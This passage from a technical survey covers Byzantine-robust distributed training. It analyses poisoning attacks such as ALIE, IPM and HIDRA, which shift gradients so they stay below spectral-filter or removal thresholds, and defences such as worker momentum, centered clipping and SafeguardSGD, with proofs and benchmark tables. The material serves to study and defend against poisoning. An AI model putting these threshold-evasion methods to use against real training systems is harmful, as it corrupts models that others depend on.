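A neural network may have a million parameters and only 50 workers, which makes a shared shift harder to see. Suppose the noise is independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σ in each, and 10 of the 50 workers are Byzantine. An omniscient attacker sends the honest mean minus zσ in every coordinate. The shift has squared length z²dσ², so at z = 0.3 it adds a variance of

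$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3^2 \times 10^6\,\sigma^2 = 14{,}400\,\sigma^2$$

along one direction. This is enormous compared with the true variance of σ² in any fixed direction. But a server with only 50 messages also sees large variances that arise by chance. Each honest worker's noise has squared length of about dσ² and is nearly perpendicular to the others' noise. It therefore creates a direction of its own with a variance of about dσ²/n = 20,000σ². The top eigenvector then reflects honest noise, and a filter that follows it removes honest messages first.

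The shift produces the largest eigenvalue only if δ(1 − δ)z² is greater than 1/n, regardless of the number of parameters. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 51, z has to exceed 0.35. The corrected z_max for ALIE in this case was 0.28, so the attack can stay below the threshold.

The filter still limits larger shifts, but at z = 0.35 the plain average is off by 0.07σ per coordinate at each step. This is half the noise in the average, but after 100 steps the total shift is about five times the total noise. Adding workers lowers the limit on z only in proportion to 1/√n. For normal noise, the guarantee that Diakonikolas and Kane describe needs on the order of d/δ² samples, which here means 25 million workers, ignoring constants. Real gradient noise is uneven and correlated, so the exact limits will differ.

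### HIDRA and the replies to it

Spectral filters also require a lot of computation, a weakness that Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) exploit with an attack called HIDRA in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*. A covariance matrix for d parameters has d² entries, and the time needed to compute its top eigenvector exactly grows like d³. They estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for only 10,000 parameters. Practical versions therefore divide each message into chunks of, for example, 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) suggests such a division to save computation, although it requires somewhat more samples.

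HIDRA attacks all the chunks at once. In each chunk, the Byzantine workers shift their gradients against the honest mean as far as they can while keeping the variance below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing. The errors in c equally affected chunks combine to √c times the error in one. A network with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so the total error is about 41 times the error in one chunk.

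Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA on iid data with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when the server used a chunked filter.

| Dataset | Attacker sees all honest gradients | Attacker sees only its own workers' gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 |

Older attacks, including IPM, cause a drop of less than five points in the same setting. HIDRA's error is already very large at each step, so it does damage without accumulation. This makes it stronger evidence against chunking than against rules without memory.

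With 100 workers, the server can avoid the computational bottleneck that Choudhary and colleagues argue is fundamental. The non-zero eigenvalues of the d × d covariance matrix are the same as those of an n × n matrix built from the inner products of the centred messages. Computing that smaller matrix takes about n²d operations, or 17 billion for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 1.7 trillion when the coordinates are processed in chunks of 1,000. Choudhary and colleagues themselves mention approximate methods whose number of operations grows like n²d. The bottleneck is therefore serious only when n is large as well as d.

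They also attacked Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer filter. The filter finds the top direction on a random sample of coordinates and does not recompute it after each removal. The attacker can place one message very far away as a decoy and the others closer in, along a perpendicular direction. The decoy determines the top direction, so the filter removes the decoy and keeps the attacker's other messages. In a test on 1,000 coordinates of CIFAR-10 gradients, the error kept growing as the attacker moved its messages further out. The test covered a single step, not a full training run. Filters that recompute the direction after each removal do not have this weakness.

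*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) responded to HIDRA with RandEigen, a filter that needs no chunks. RandEigen randomly projects all messages onto far fewer dimensions, which roughly preserves the distances between them, and looks for the top direction there. It stops when the largest eigenvalue stops changing, so the attacker has no fixed threshold to aim for. With 20 Byzantine workers out of 100, RandEigen kept accuracy under HIDRA at 93.4% on MNIST and 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with about 10% on both for the chunked filter. It was also about 15 times faster.

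The guarantee for RandEigen is much weaker than these results. It assumes that fewer than one in twelve workers are Byzantine, and it limits the expected error to √20(2/δ + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the noisiest direction. This factor is about 116 at δ = 1/12 and grows as δ falls. Lee and colleagues also note that the version of HIDRA they tested was tuned to defences with a fixed threshold, so an attack designed for RandEigen could be more effective.

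Spectral filters help less against attacks that resemble ordinary training. *SpectralKrum* (2025) combined a spectral filter with Krum and compared the combination with eight other defences under seven attack families. The filter helped when malicious messages added variance outside the few directions in which honest updates normally move, but gave no advantage when the messages stayed within those directions.

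Lee and colleagues did not test ALIE or IPM. They acknowledge that an attack might succeed over a whole training run by biasing each step only slightly, and they leave such attacks to future work.

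## Lowering the noise with worker momentum

ALIE hides its shift in the honest workers' noise, so reducing that noise limits how large a shift it can hide. In the defence that Karimireddy and colleagues analysed, each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average instead of its latest gradient. The average contains much less noise but keeps any constant shift, so the attacker must either use a much smaller shift or stand out from the honest workers.

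### What averaging does to noise and to a shift

At each step, honest worker i computes

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

and sends m_{i,t}. A gradient that is k steps old has weight (1 − β)β^k in this average. The weights become small after about 1/(1 − β) steps, so β = 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 gradients. If the noise at different steps is independent with variance σ², the variance of the average settles at

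$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^{2k} = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

A constant shift b passes through unchanged, because the weights add up to one.

| β | Steps averaged (approx.) | Noise in an honest message | Shift of 0.3σ relative to that noise | Lasting loss if the attacker scales its shift down with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 0.3 | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 1.3 | 1/19 |
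| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 4.2 | 1/199 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02σ | 13 | 1/1,999 |

Byzantine workers don't have to use momentum, but it makes the honest workers' messages less noisy, so a shifted message stands out more. At β = 0.99, a message that is 0.3σ from the true gradient in some coordinate is 4.2 standard deviations away, measured by the spread of the honest workers' momentum. To stay as inconspicuous as before, the attacker has to cut its shift to about 0.02σ. On the quadratic loss, the lasting error is proportional to the square of the shift, so it falls by a factor of about 200.

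Momentum also distinguishes between the honest and fake spikes behind the lower bound for rules without memory. In the earlier numerical example, with β = 0.99, honest spikes lower every worker's average by about 0.18, give or take 0.07. If the Byzantine workers share the fake spikes equally, their averages drop by about 0.9 and the honest workers' averages do not change. The median of the averages is close to the right answer in both cases.

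### Why the server cannot do the averaging afterwards

Most training software applies momentum at the server, after aggregation. If the server takes a plain average, the order makes no difference. With a median or any other non-linear rule, it does:

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \beta^k\,\mathrm{Agg}(g_{1,t-k},\dots,g_{n,t-k})}_{\text{momentum at the server}} \;\ne\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Agg}\Big(\sum_k \beta^k g_{1,t-k},\dots,\sum_k \beta^k g_{n,t-k}\Big)}_{\text{momentum at the workers}}$$

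Suppose 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine and move the median by 0.36σ at every step. If the server averages these medians over time, the result is still off by 0.36σ. If each worker instead averages its own gradients before sending them, using momentum with β = 0.9, the noise in the messages is only 0.23σ, and the attacker can move the median by only about 0.08σ.

The averaging must happen separately for each worker before aggregation. The server could do this by storing one running average per worker, but for 50 workers and a million parameters it would have to store 50 million numbers. Moving the averaging to the server would gain the attacker nothing, because it could choose its raw messages to produce any running average it wanted.

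*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* measured the ratio of variance to squared gradient length, on which the guarantees of Krum, the median and Bulyan depend. In 394 of 400 training runs under attack, the honest gradients never met Krum's condition. In the other six, they met a rule's condition for at most four of 3,000 steps.

The paper's version of momentum adds up past gradients without the factor 1 − β, so the variance grows. If the true gradient keeps its direction, the squared length of the accumulated gradient grows faster than the variance, and the ratio of variance to squared length is multiplied by (1 − β)/(1 + β). If the direction keeps changing, successive gradients partly cancel, so the benefit shrinks and momentum can even increase the ratio. In the experiments, successive gradients were aligned for the first few dozen steps, then the alignment alternated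 between positive and negative. The paper therefore recommends the highest β and the lowest learning rate that do not harm training without an attacker.

### Centered clipping

Worker momentum still needs a robust aggregation rule at the server. Karimireddy and colleagues paired it with centered clipping, which updates a reference point v, normally the server's previous output:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

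Messages within the clipping radius τ of v count in full. A message farther away keeps its direction from v but counts as if it were at distance τ. The server can repeat the calculation from the new v, although one pass is often enough in practice.

The five messages in the earlier example were 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.5 and the Byzantine −9. If the previous output was 0.8, their differences from it are −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and −9.8. With τ = 0.5, clipping changes the last two to 0.5 and −0.5. The clipped differences sum to 0.1, so v moves by 0.1/5 to 0.82. Further passes bring it to 0.83, which matches the trimmed mean. Each Byzantine worker can move v by at most τ/n = 0.1 in a pass.

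The result depends on the radius τ. With τ = 10 the server clips nothing and returns the plain average, −1. With a very small τ it can barely follow the honest workers, because v moves by at most τ per pass. If the previous output had been 5 instead of 0.8, one pass with τ = 0.5 would only have brought v to 4.5. An attacker can also exploit this dependence on the previous output.

The work grows in proportion to the number of workers, whereas Krum has to compare every pair. For δ up to 0.1 and a suitable radius, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that after l passes

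$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_l - \bar m\rVert^2 \le 3\,(9.7\delta)^l\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_0 - \bar m\rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

where m̄ is the honest mean and ρ² again bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages. The first term is the error left over from the starting point. The second is the earlier cδρ² bound with c = 4000.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem covers any aggregation rule that meets the cδρ² standard, not just centered clipping. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves, that honest gradients are unbiased with variance at most σ², and that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. The loss need not be convex. Without constants and smaller terms, the result after T steps is

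$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

The 1/n part is the usual error of distributed SGD, which falls as more workers join. The δ part comes from the attackers, and adding workers does not reduce it if the Byzantine share stays the same. Both parts go to zero as T grows, so a longer run can make the average squared gradient as small as desired. Algorithms without memory cannot do this on some problems.

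With q Byzantine workers, 1/n + δ equals (1 + q)/n. Ignoring constants, training with five attackers among 50 workers therefore takes six times as many steps to reach the same bound as it would with none.

The proof ties momentum to the learning rate η by setting 1 − β = 8Lη. A worker's average is slightly out of date because it contains gradients from earlier models. Over the 1/(1 − β) steps that the average mainly covers, the model moves by about η/(1 − β) = 1/(8L) times the length of a typical update. The true gradient can change by at most L times that distance, or one eighth of the update's length. This limit holds however long the memory is, as long as η shrinks in proportion to 1 − β.

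For a long run, the theorem sets η in proportion to 1/√T. The noise variance in each honest message is roughly proportional to 1 − β, so it also falls like 1/√T, and the attacker's room shrinks with it. A larger Byzantine share calls for a smaller learning rate and a β closer to one. (A remark after the theorem prints this scaling upside down, but the theorem itself and the advice in the text agree.)

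Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, extended the approach to rules that fail the cδρ² standard. They ask only that, for every set S of n − q messages with mean m̄_S,

$$\lVert \mathrm{Agg}(m_1,\dots,m_n) - \bar m_S\rVert \le \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\lVert m_i - m_j\rVert$$

The honest workers form one such set, so the condition limits the server's error to λ times the largest distance between two honest messages. The median and Krum meet this condition without first averaging messages in groups. Their error may not be zero even when there are no attackers, but momentum brings the honest messages closer together, which shrinks the error. However, the largest distance can be much greater than a typical one. The criterion of Allouah and colleagues avoids this problem by using the variance of the honest messages.

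### How much accuracy momentum recovers

The largest of these experiments is in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), the final version of the variance-ratio paper. It tested ALIE and IPM against six defences in 736 configurations, each with five random seeds, for a total of 3,680 runs. In some configurations, an attack lowered the highest accuracy by at least 20%. Worker momentum raised the accuracy in all of these cases, and by at least 20% in more than 60% of them. In the rest, the gain was smaller, so momentum did not always undo the damage.

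Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 in the IPM test. Each worker used only 32 images per step, which kept the noise high and made ALIE and IPM harder to resist. Momentum generally improved all five rules they tried: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, trimmed mean, Krum and centered clipping. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and under ALIE and IPM it came very close to training without an attacker. Both of these tests had a much larger share of Byzantine workers than the 10% for which the paper proves that centered clipping works.

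### Larger batches

A batch 19 times as large lowers the variance as much as momentum with β = 0.9 does. It requires 19 times as much computation at each step, but every gradient comes from the current model, so there is no lag. Larger batches also help when the attacker takes over different workers at every step, a case where momentum has no guarantee.

With a fixed batch size and no momentum, however, some error persists. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that even using all the data would not remove the noise completely if training includes random cropping or flipping of images.

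Their theorem also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation when workers do use momentum. If each worker can compute C gradients in total, batches of size b allow T = C/b steps. The leading term depends on σ²/(bT) = σ²/C, so batch size doesn't change it. Larger batches have two smaller effects. They shrink a term proportional to δσ²/b, but they leave fewer steps for the model to move away from its starting point. The best batch size should therefore grow with the share of Byzantine workers. Yang, Shi and Li reached this conclusion in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2024). They also proposed rescaling the server's update to a fixed length, because large batches can reduce accuracy even without an attack.

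### Variance reduction

Variance reduction exploits the fact that the noise in one mini-batch is similar at two nearby models. The worker computes the gradient on the same batch ξ at both the new model and the previous one, and uses the difference to bring its running average up to date:

$$m_t = g(x_t;\xi_t) + \beta\,\big(m_{t-1} - g(x_{t-1};\xi_t)\big)$$

This corrects the lag of ordinary momentum but requires computing two gradients per step. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with this correction the average squared gradient after T steps falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 10⁻⁴ then takes on the order of 10⁶ steps instead of 10⁸. The faster rate requires the gradient on each batch to change smoothly with the model, which is a stronger assumption than smoothness of the overall loss.

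Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantines*, proposed a related method, Byz-VR-MARINA. At most steps, each honest worker sends the server's last aggregate plus a gradient difference of this kind. Because all honest workers start from the same vector, their messages vary only in the gradient differences, which become small as the model converges. Occasionally every worker computes an exact gradient over all its data, which prevents errors from building up but takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

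*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) compared this method with several forms of momentum. Its experiments used ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with the images spread evenly over 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. To save communication, workers sent only about a tenth of the entries in each message. ALIE used the strength from the 2019 formula, whose corrected version gives z = 0.67 for these worker counts. The table gives the best test accuracy in 5,000 steps when the server mixed each message with its nearest neighbours and then took the geometric median.

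| Method | ALIE | IPM | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed gradients, no momentum | 65.9 | 61.0 | 67.6 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 50.8 | 42.9 | 71.1 |
| Single momentum | 64.1 | 64.9 | 80.9 |
| Double momentum | 63.5 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| Double momentum with variance reduction | 68.6 | 66.2 | 82.3 |

Momentum made a large difference without an attack, but under ALIE the method without momentum did slightly better than those with single or double momentum. The methods also compressed their messages differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of momentum. Still, 17 points is a large loss for a defence meant to stop this attack. Adding variance reduction to double momentum gave the best results, although it used two gradients per step where plain momentum used one. Byz-VR-MARINA did worst under both attacks, and its result under ALIE varied greatly between the three random seeds.

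With double momentum, the worker keeps a running average of its running average. Li and colleagues proved that this cuts the noise variance further, by nearly half when 1 − β is small. But the second average also doubles the lag. A single average with 1 − β half as large has almost the same noise and the same lag, so the halving is not much of an advantage by itself. The stronger argument for double momentum is that it limits the error from compression. It did help when the data were unevenly spread. Under ALIE, with the same aggregation, it reached 55.8%, compared with 20.2% for single momentum.

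### Relaxed smoothness

The 2021 theorem assumes a single limit L on how fast the gradient can change anywhere. Even a simple loss like ‖x‖⁴ has no such limit, because its gradient changes faster the further x is from zero. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) lets the limit grow with the length of the gradient, as L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖. Workers still send momentum, but the server rescales the aggregate to length one before using it, so a steep region cannot cause a huge step.

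They proved that the smallest expected gradient length over K steps falls as K^(−1/4), down to a floor that depends on how much the workers' data differ. The floor is zero for iid data. Squaring the length gives K^(−1/2), the same rate as in the 2021 theorem, so the weaker assumption does not worsen how the rate scales with K.

The experiments included a language model with about 0.4 million parameters, which learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Three of the 20 workers were Byzantine, and each worker had a different part of the text. ALIE used z = 1, far above the 0.07 that the corrected formula gives for these numbers of workers. With Krum as the aggregation rule, the new method reached a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 11.6 for ordinary worker momentum. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next character, so lower is better. Bolatov and colleagues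 do not list a run without an attack beside these results, so it is hard to judge how much harm ALIE did.

### Byzantine-robust Muon

Muon is a recent optimiser that treats each layer's update as a matrix and evens it out so that a few directions don't dominate the step. In the Byzantine-robust version that Malinovsky and colleagues studied, workers send momentum, the server aggregates it robustly, and Muon then evens out the result. In the main tests, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five Byzantine workers out of 25, β = 0.9 and very unevenly distributed data.

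These tests provide little evidence about resistance to ALIE, because the attack used z = 0.1, which the paper calls "a mild setting". The corrected 2019 formula would allow 0.25. Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell only from 72.4% to 69.5%. A stronger attack shifted every coordinate against the honest mean by about 0.45 standard deviations of the honest messages. It lowered the worst-class accuracy to 25.1% and the average over classes from 88.0% to 74.0%.

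Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In 300-round runs, Muon's perplexity per byte was 2.55 without an attack and 2.71 under ALIE, again at z = 0.1. But the attacked runs had only seven honest workers, compared with nine in the clean runs. Two other attacks gave 2.70 and 2.71, so much of the increase may come from having two fewer honest workers rather than from the attacks.

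A longer experiment removed this difference by keeping seven honest workers throughout. It did not include ALIE, but it included a shift of about 0.26 standard deviations against the honest mean. With worker momentum, the shift raised perplexity from 1.88 to 1.92 under Muon and from 5.0 to 6.7 under ordinary SGD. The same defence can therefore give very different results against the same attack, depending on the optimiser.

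### What momentum costs

A long memory makes training slow to react. The gradients in a worker's message are on average β/(1 − β) steps old, which is nine steps at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. On the quadratic loss with curvature μ, the model overshoots the minimum and oscillates once η exceeds about (1 − β)/(4μ). The theorem's rule, η = (1 − β)/(8L), stays below that, but at β = 0.99 it makes the learning rate a hundredth of what it could be without momentum. A worker that takes part only occasionally has an even more outdated average.

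Malinovsky and colleagues varied β in their CIFAR-10 tests while keeping the learning rate fixed. The table gives accuracies averaged over classes, with and without the shift of 0.45 standard deviations against the mean.

| Optimiser | β = 0 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no attack | 47.1 | 50.6 | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| SGD, attacked | 40.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 15.1 |
| Muon, no attack | 75.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 78.3 |
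| Muon, attacked | 73.4 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 51.0 |

Under attack, SGD did best with no momentum and Muon with a moderate amount, but the damage grew steadily with β, from 2 points to 27. The theory for iid data suggests the opposite, but these workers held very different data. Momentum does not shrink lasting differences between workers, so much of the variation that hides the attacker remained. The runs were also short, at 500 rounds. Another possible reason is that this attack opposes the current honest mean. Without momentum, that mean is noisy and often changes sign, so the attacker's shifts partly cancel. Momentum steadies the mean, so the shifts may cancel less.

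Bolatov and colleagues, by contrast, found that β between 0.9 and 0.99 worked better than lower values on unevenly distributed MNIST data, under an attack that reversed the gradient. The best β evidently depends on the task, the length of training and the attack, and the server does not know the attack in advance.

Centered clipping adds a radius, τ, to tune. In theory, the right τ depends on the spread of the honest messages and the share of Byzantine workers, and the server knows neither. The radius also has to shrink as β rises, and Karimireddy and colleagues multiplied it by 1 − β. In their test, values from 0.1 to 1,000 all gave similar accuracy, but that test used no momentum. In the Muon experiments, centered clipping reached 76.3% without an attack, compared with 89.2% for plain averaging.

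The constants in the proofs are too large to guide practice. Centered clipping has c = 4000, so five Byzantine workers out of 50 multiply the number of steps needed for a given bound by 1 + 5 × 4000, or about 20,000. Without the constants, the multiplier was six. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make c small, and their experiments give no sign that training slows down this much. For Muon, the noise terms have an extra factor of about 23 for a layer with a 512 × 512 weight matrix.

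## Tracking each worker and removing suspects

Worker momentum lets every worker take part and relies on the aggregation rule to limit the damage. A second family of defences records each worker's gradients and expels workers whose records drift away from the rest. The server then takes a plain average of the remaining workers' gradients. It uses the records only to judge workers, so each model update uses fresh gradients and avoids the lag that momentum causes.

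### Byzantine SGD for convex losses

Alistarh and colleagues designed their 2018 method for convex losses. It assumes that the noise in an honest gradient never exceeds a fixed length V, and it keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point x₁. The server maintains two running sums for each worker i:

$$B_i = \sum_{t} g_{i,t}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{t} \langle g_{i,t},\, x_t - x_1\rangle$$

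B_i is a vector and A_i is a single number. Together they limit the harm a worker can do. For a convex loss with its minimum at x*, the excess loss f(x_t) − f(x*) is at most ⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x*⟩. The errors in worker i's gradients therefore matter only through their inner products with x_t − x*. The server doesn't know x*, but it can split x_t − x* into (x_t − x₁) + (x₁ − x*), which gives

$$\sum_t \langle g_{i,t} - \nabla f(x_t),\, x_t - x^*\rangle = (A_i - A_\star) + \langle B_i - B_\star,\, x_1 - x^*\rangle$$

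Here A⋆ and B⋆ are the sums that a worker with noiseless gradients would have. Since x* lies within D of x₁, the last term is at most D‖B_i − B⋆‖. A worker whose two sums stay close to A⋆ and B⋆ therefore cannot do much harm, wherever the minimum is.

The distance between an honest worker's sums and these values grows only as √T. With high probability, B_i stays within 2V√(TC) of B⋆, where C is a logarithmic factor, and this limit does not depend on the number of parameters. Since the server does not know A⋆ or B⋆, it replaces A⋆ with the median of the workers' numbers and B⋆ with the sum of any worker for which more than half of all workers' sums lie within R = 4V√(TC) of its own. It then removes workers whose sums lie too far from these references. Before using a worker's current gradient, it also removes the worker if that gradient is more than 4V from a similar reference.

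The paper's algorithm removes a worker once B_i is more than R from the reference. That limit is too strict for the proof, because the reference may belong to a Byzantine worker. The reference can be R away from one honest worker's sum, which can be R away from another's, so the limit must be 2R to guarantee that every honest worker stays. Raising the limit to 2R changes the constants but not the rate.

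With 50 workers, 10,000 steps and a 1% chance of failure, C is about 20 and R is about 1,800V. A worker could therefore drift by an average of 0.18V per step. Over a million steps, the average permitted drift falls to 0.02V.

Ignoring logarithms, the average of the models visited then satisfies

$$f(\bar x) - f(x^*) \lesssim \frac{LD^2}{T} + \frac{DV}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{\delta D V}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The first two terms are the usual error of distributed SGD, and the third comes from the Byzantine workers. Alistarh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the third term. Once the first term is negligible, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ². With 5 Byzantine workers out of 50, training needs 1.5 times as many steps as with none.

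This method is weak outside convex problems because it sets one threshold for the whole run. A worker can behave honestly for most of the run and use up all the deviation the threshold allows in a short burst. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this attack on a neural network with ten workers. For five passes over the data, four Byzantine workers sent −5 times their gradients, which made the server's average −1.4 times the true gradient. Over the whole run, their sums deviated no more than an honest worker's might, so the server did not remove them. When the burst began in the first 75 passes, the model's weights overflowed within a single pass. When it began late in training, at a much lower learning rate, accuracy fell to 11% within two passes and never recovered above 40%.

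### SafeguardSGD step by step

SafeguardSGD, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues published for non-convex losses, prevents such bursts by keeping records over limited windows. All workers start on a list of trusted workers. At each step, the server does the following:

1. It receives a gradient from every worker on the list and adds it to two sums for that worker. One sum covers a short window of T₀ steps and the other a long window of T₁ steps. Each sum restarts from zero when its window ends.
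2. For each window, it looks for a worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of all workers' sums. That worker's sum becomes the reference.
3. It removes from the list any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold from the reference in either window. The removal takes effect at the next step.
4. It moves the model along the plain average of the gradients it received in this step, and adds a little random noise.

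The thresholds are proportional to √T₀ and √T₁, because honest sums drift apart at that rate. The proof uses 8V√(TC) for a window of T steps. (The algorithm divides each gradient by the number of trusted workers before adding it, so the threshold has to shrink by a factor of n as well. The proof includes this factor, but the printed lemma omits it.)

The short window is long enough to prove that the loss keeps falling while the gradient is large. The long window is for saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. The added noise pushes the model off such a point, but so slowly that Byzantine workers could cancel the push with very small shifts. A longer record limits those shifts. In the theorem, for a run of T steps, the short window grows like √T and the long one like T^(5/8). Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps would have windows of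 1,000 and about 5,600 steps. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) also lists T^(5/8) for the method's dependence on its history.

Removal is permanent in the basic version. In a variant, the server restores every worker to the list at the end of each long window, so a worker that malfunctions for a while can return. The theorem still holds because its proof applies to each window separately.

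### Why a hidden attacker can do only limited harm

A Byzantine worker can avoid removal by staying within the thresholds. Let e_t be the error that all the Byzantine workers together add to the server's average at step t. Each trusted worker's total error over a window of T steps is at most of order V√T, ignoring logarithms. There are δn Byzantine workers, and averaging divides their contribution by about n, so

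$$\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \Big\rVert \lesssim \delta V\sqrt{T}$$

Over a window, the attack therefore accumulates no faster than noise.

If the gradient stayed at g throughout the window, it would lower the loss by about ηT‖g‖². Given the total above, the attack could undo at most ηδV√T‖g‖ of that decrease. Training would make progress as long as ‖g‖ exceeded δV/√T, which is 0.001V when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and the window is 10,000 steps.

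But the gradient changes as the model moves, so the attacker could try to push hard when a push does most harm and reverse it later, keeping the total small. The proof excludes this by tracing the change in the gradient back to the attack itself. Take the loss f(x) = ‖x‖²/2, whose gradient is x. The earlier errors have displaced the model by −η times their sum, so the gradient has changed by the same amount. Apart from factors of η, the harm from later errors acting on this changed gradient is

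$$\sum_t \Big\langle \sum_{k<t} e_k,\; e_t \Big\rangle = \frac12\Big(\Big\lVert \sum_t e_t\Big\rVert^2 - \sum_t \lVert e_t\rVert^2\Big)$$

The right-hand side is at most half the square of the total, which is of order δ²V²T, however the pushes are timed. For other smooth losses, the same calculation holds approximately while the model stays close to its position at the start of the window. This is why the short window lasts about 1/η steps.

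Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude that the loss falls over each window unless the average squared gradient is already of order η(δ² + 1/n)V² or less. The server can make this threshold arbitrarily low by reducing the learning rate and lengthening the windows to match. Reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of (δ² + 1/n)V²/ε⁴ steps.

### Results with ten workers, four of them Byzantine

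Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 140 passes over the data, using ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Each worker used only ten images per step. The windows were one and six passes long, or 500 and 3,000 steps. Training with the honest workers alone reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

Besides ALIE, the attackers sent reversed gradients, gradients computed from wrong labels, and gradients 1,000 steps old. The comparison included Zeno, a rule that scores each message by whether it lowers the loss on a few examples the server holds. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

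| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| Wrong labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| Old gradients | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 |

Krum tolerates fewer than four Byzantine workers out of ten, but even with three it reached only 22.4% accuracy under ALIE. On CIFAR-100, the earlier rules reached between 5% and 11% under ALIE, while SafeguardSGD reached 68.0%. The result was similar with 24 Byzantine workers out of 50 and z around 1.5.

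SafeguardSGD removed all four ALIE workers within 150 steps. At step 100, any two honest workers' gradient sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while an honest and a Byzantine sum were at least 12.5 apart. This is about the ratio expected if the noise is independent. After 100 steps, the attack's shift adds up to 30 times the typical length of one gradient's noise, while noise alone separates two honest sums by about √200, or 14, times that length. Detection took fewer steps than the 280 calculated earlier for a single coordinate because SafeguardSGD measures whole vectors.

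SafeguardSGD removed no workers in the tests with wrong labels and old gradients, and it did not need to, because including those gradients did no harm. Krum and the geometric median did poorly in these tests because they discarded most of the useful data, not because of the attack. Each returned a single worker's gradient, based on ten images. Under reversed gradients, both did worse than plain averaging, which reached 81.4%. Some of SafeguardSGD's lead therefore comes from averaging more gradients. The comparison also included no defence based on worker momentum, so it cannot show which kind of defence is better.

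With periodic resets, the model still trained well under ALIE. If each removal takes 150 steps, a reset every 3,000 steps leaves the attackers active about 5% of the time.

### An attack fitted to the thresholds

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. Each Byzantine worker sends its gradient multiplied by −0.6, which they found was just weak enough to escape removal. Accuracy fell about two points on CIFAR-10, to 89.3%, and eight points on CIFAR-100, to 60.0%. The earlier rules did far worse under the same attack, and none exceeded about 5% on CIFAR-100.

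Six honest gradients and four multiplied by −0.6 average to 0.36 times the true gradient. A higher learning rate can make up for the weaker signal but not for the extra noise. Relative to the signal, the server's average is as noisy as an average over 1.7 honest workers, even though six are honest. This may explain much of the lost accuracy.

When the attackers multiplied by −0.7 instead, SafeguardSGD caught one, two and four of them in three runs on CIFAR-10, and accuracy returned to 92.1%. On CIFAR-100, it caught two in each run, and accuracy reached 64.9%. A version with a single three-pass window removed only one worker across the three CIFAR-100 runs, and accuracy stayed at 59.8%, so the second window helped in practice as well as in the proof.

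These numbers are a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because the attack has only one adjustable parameter and opposes the gradient at every step, whether or not the window is about to restart.

### Removal compared with worker momentum

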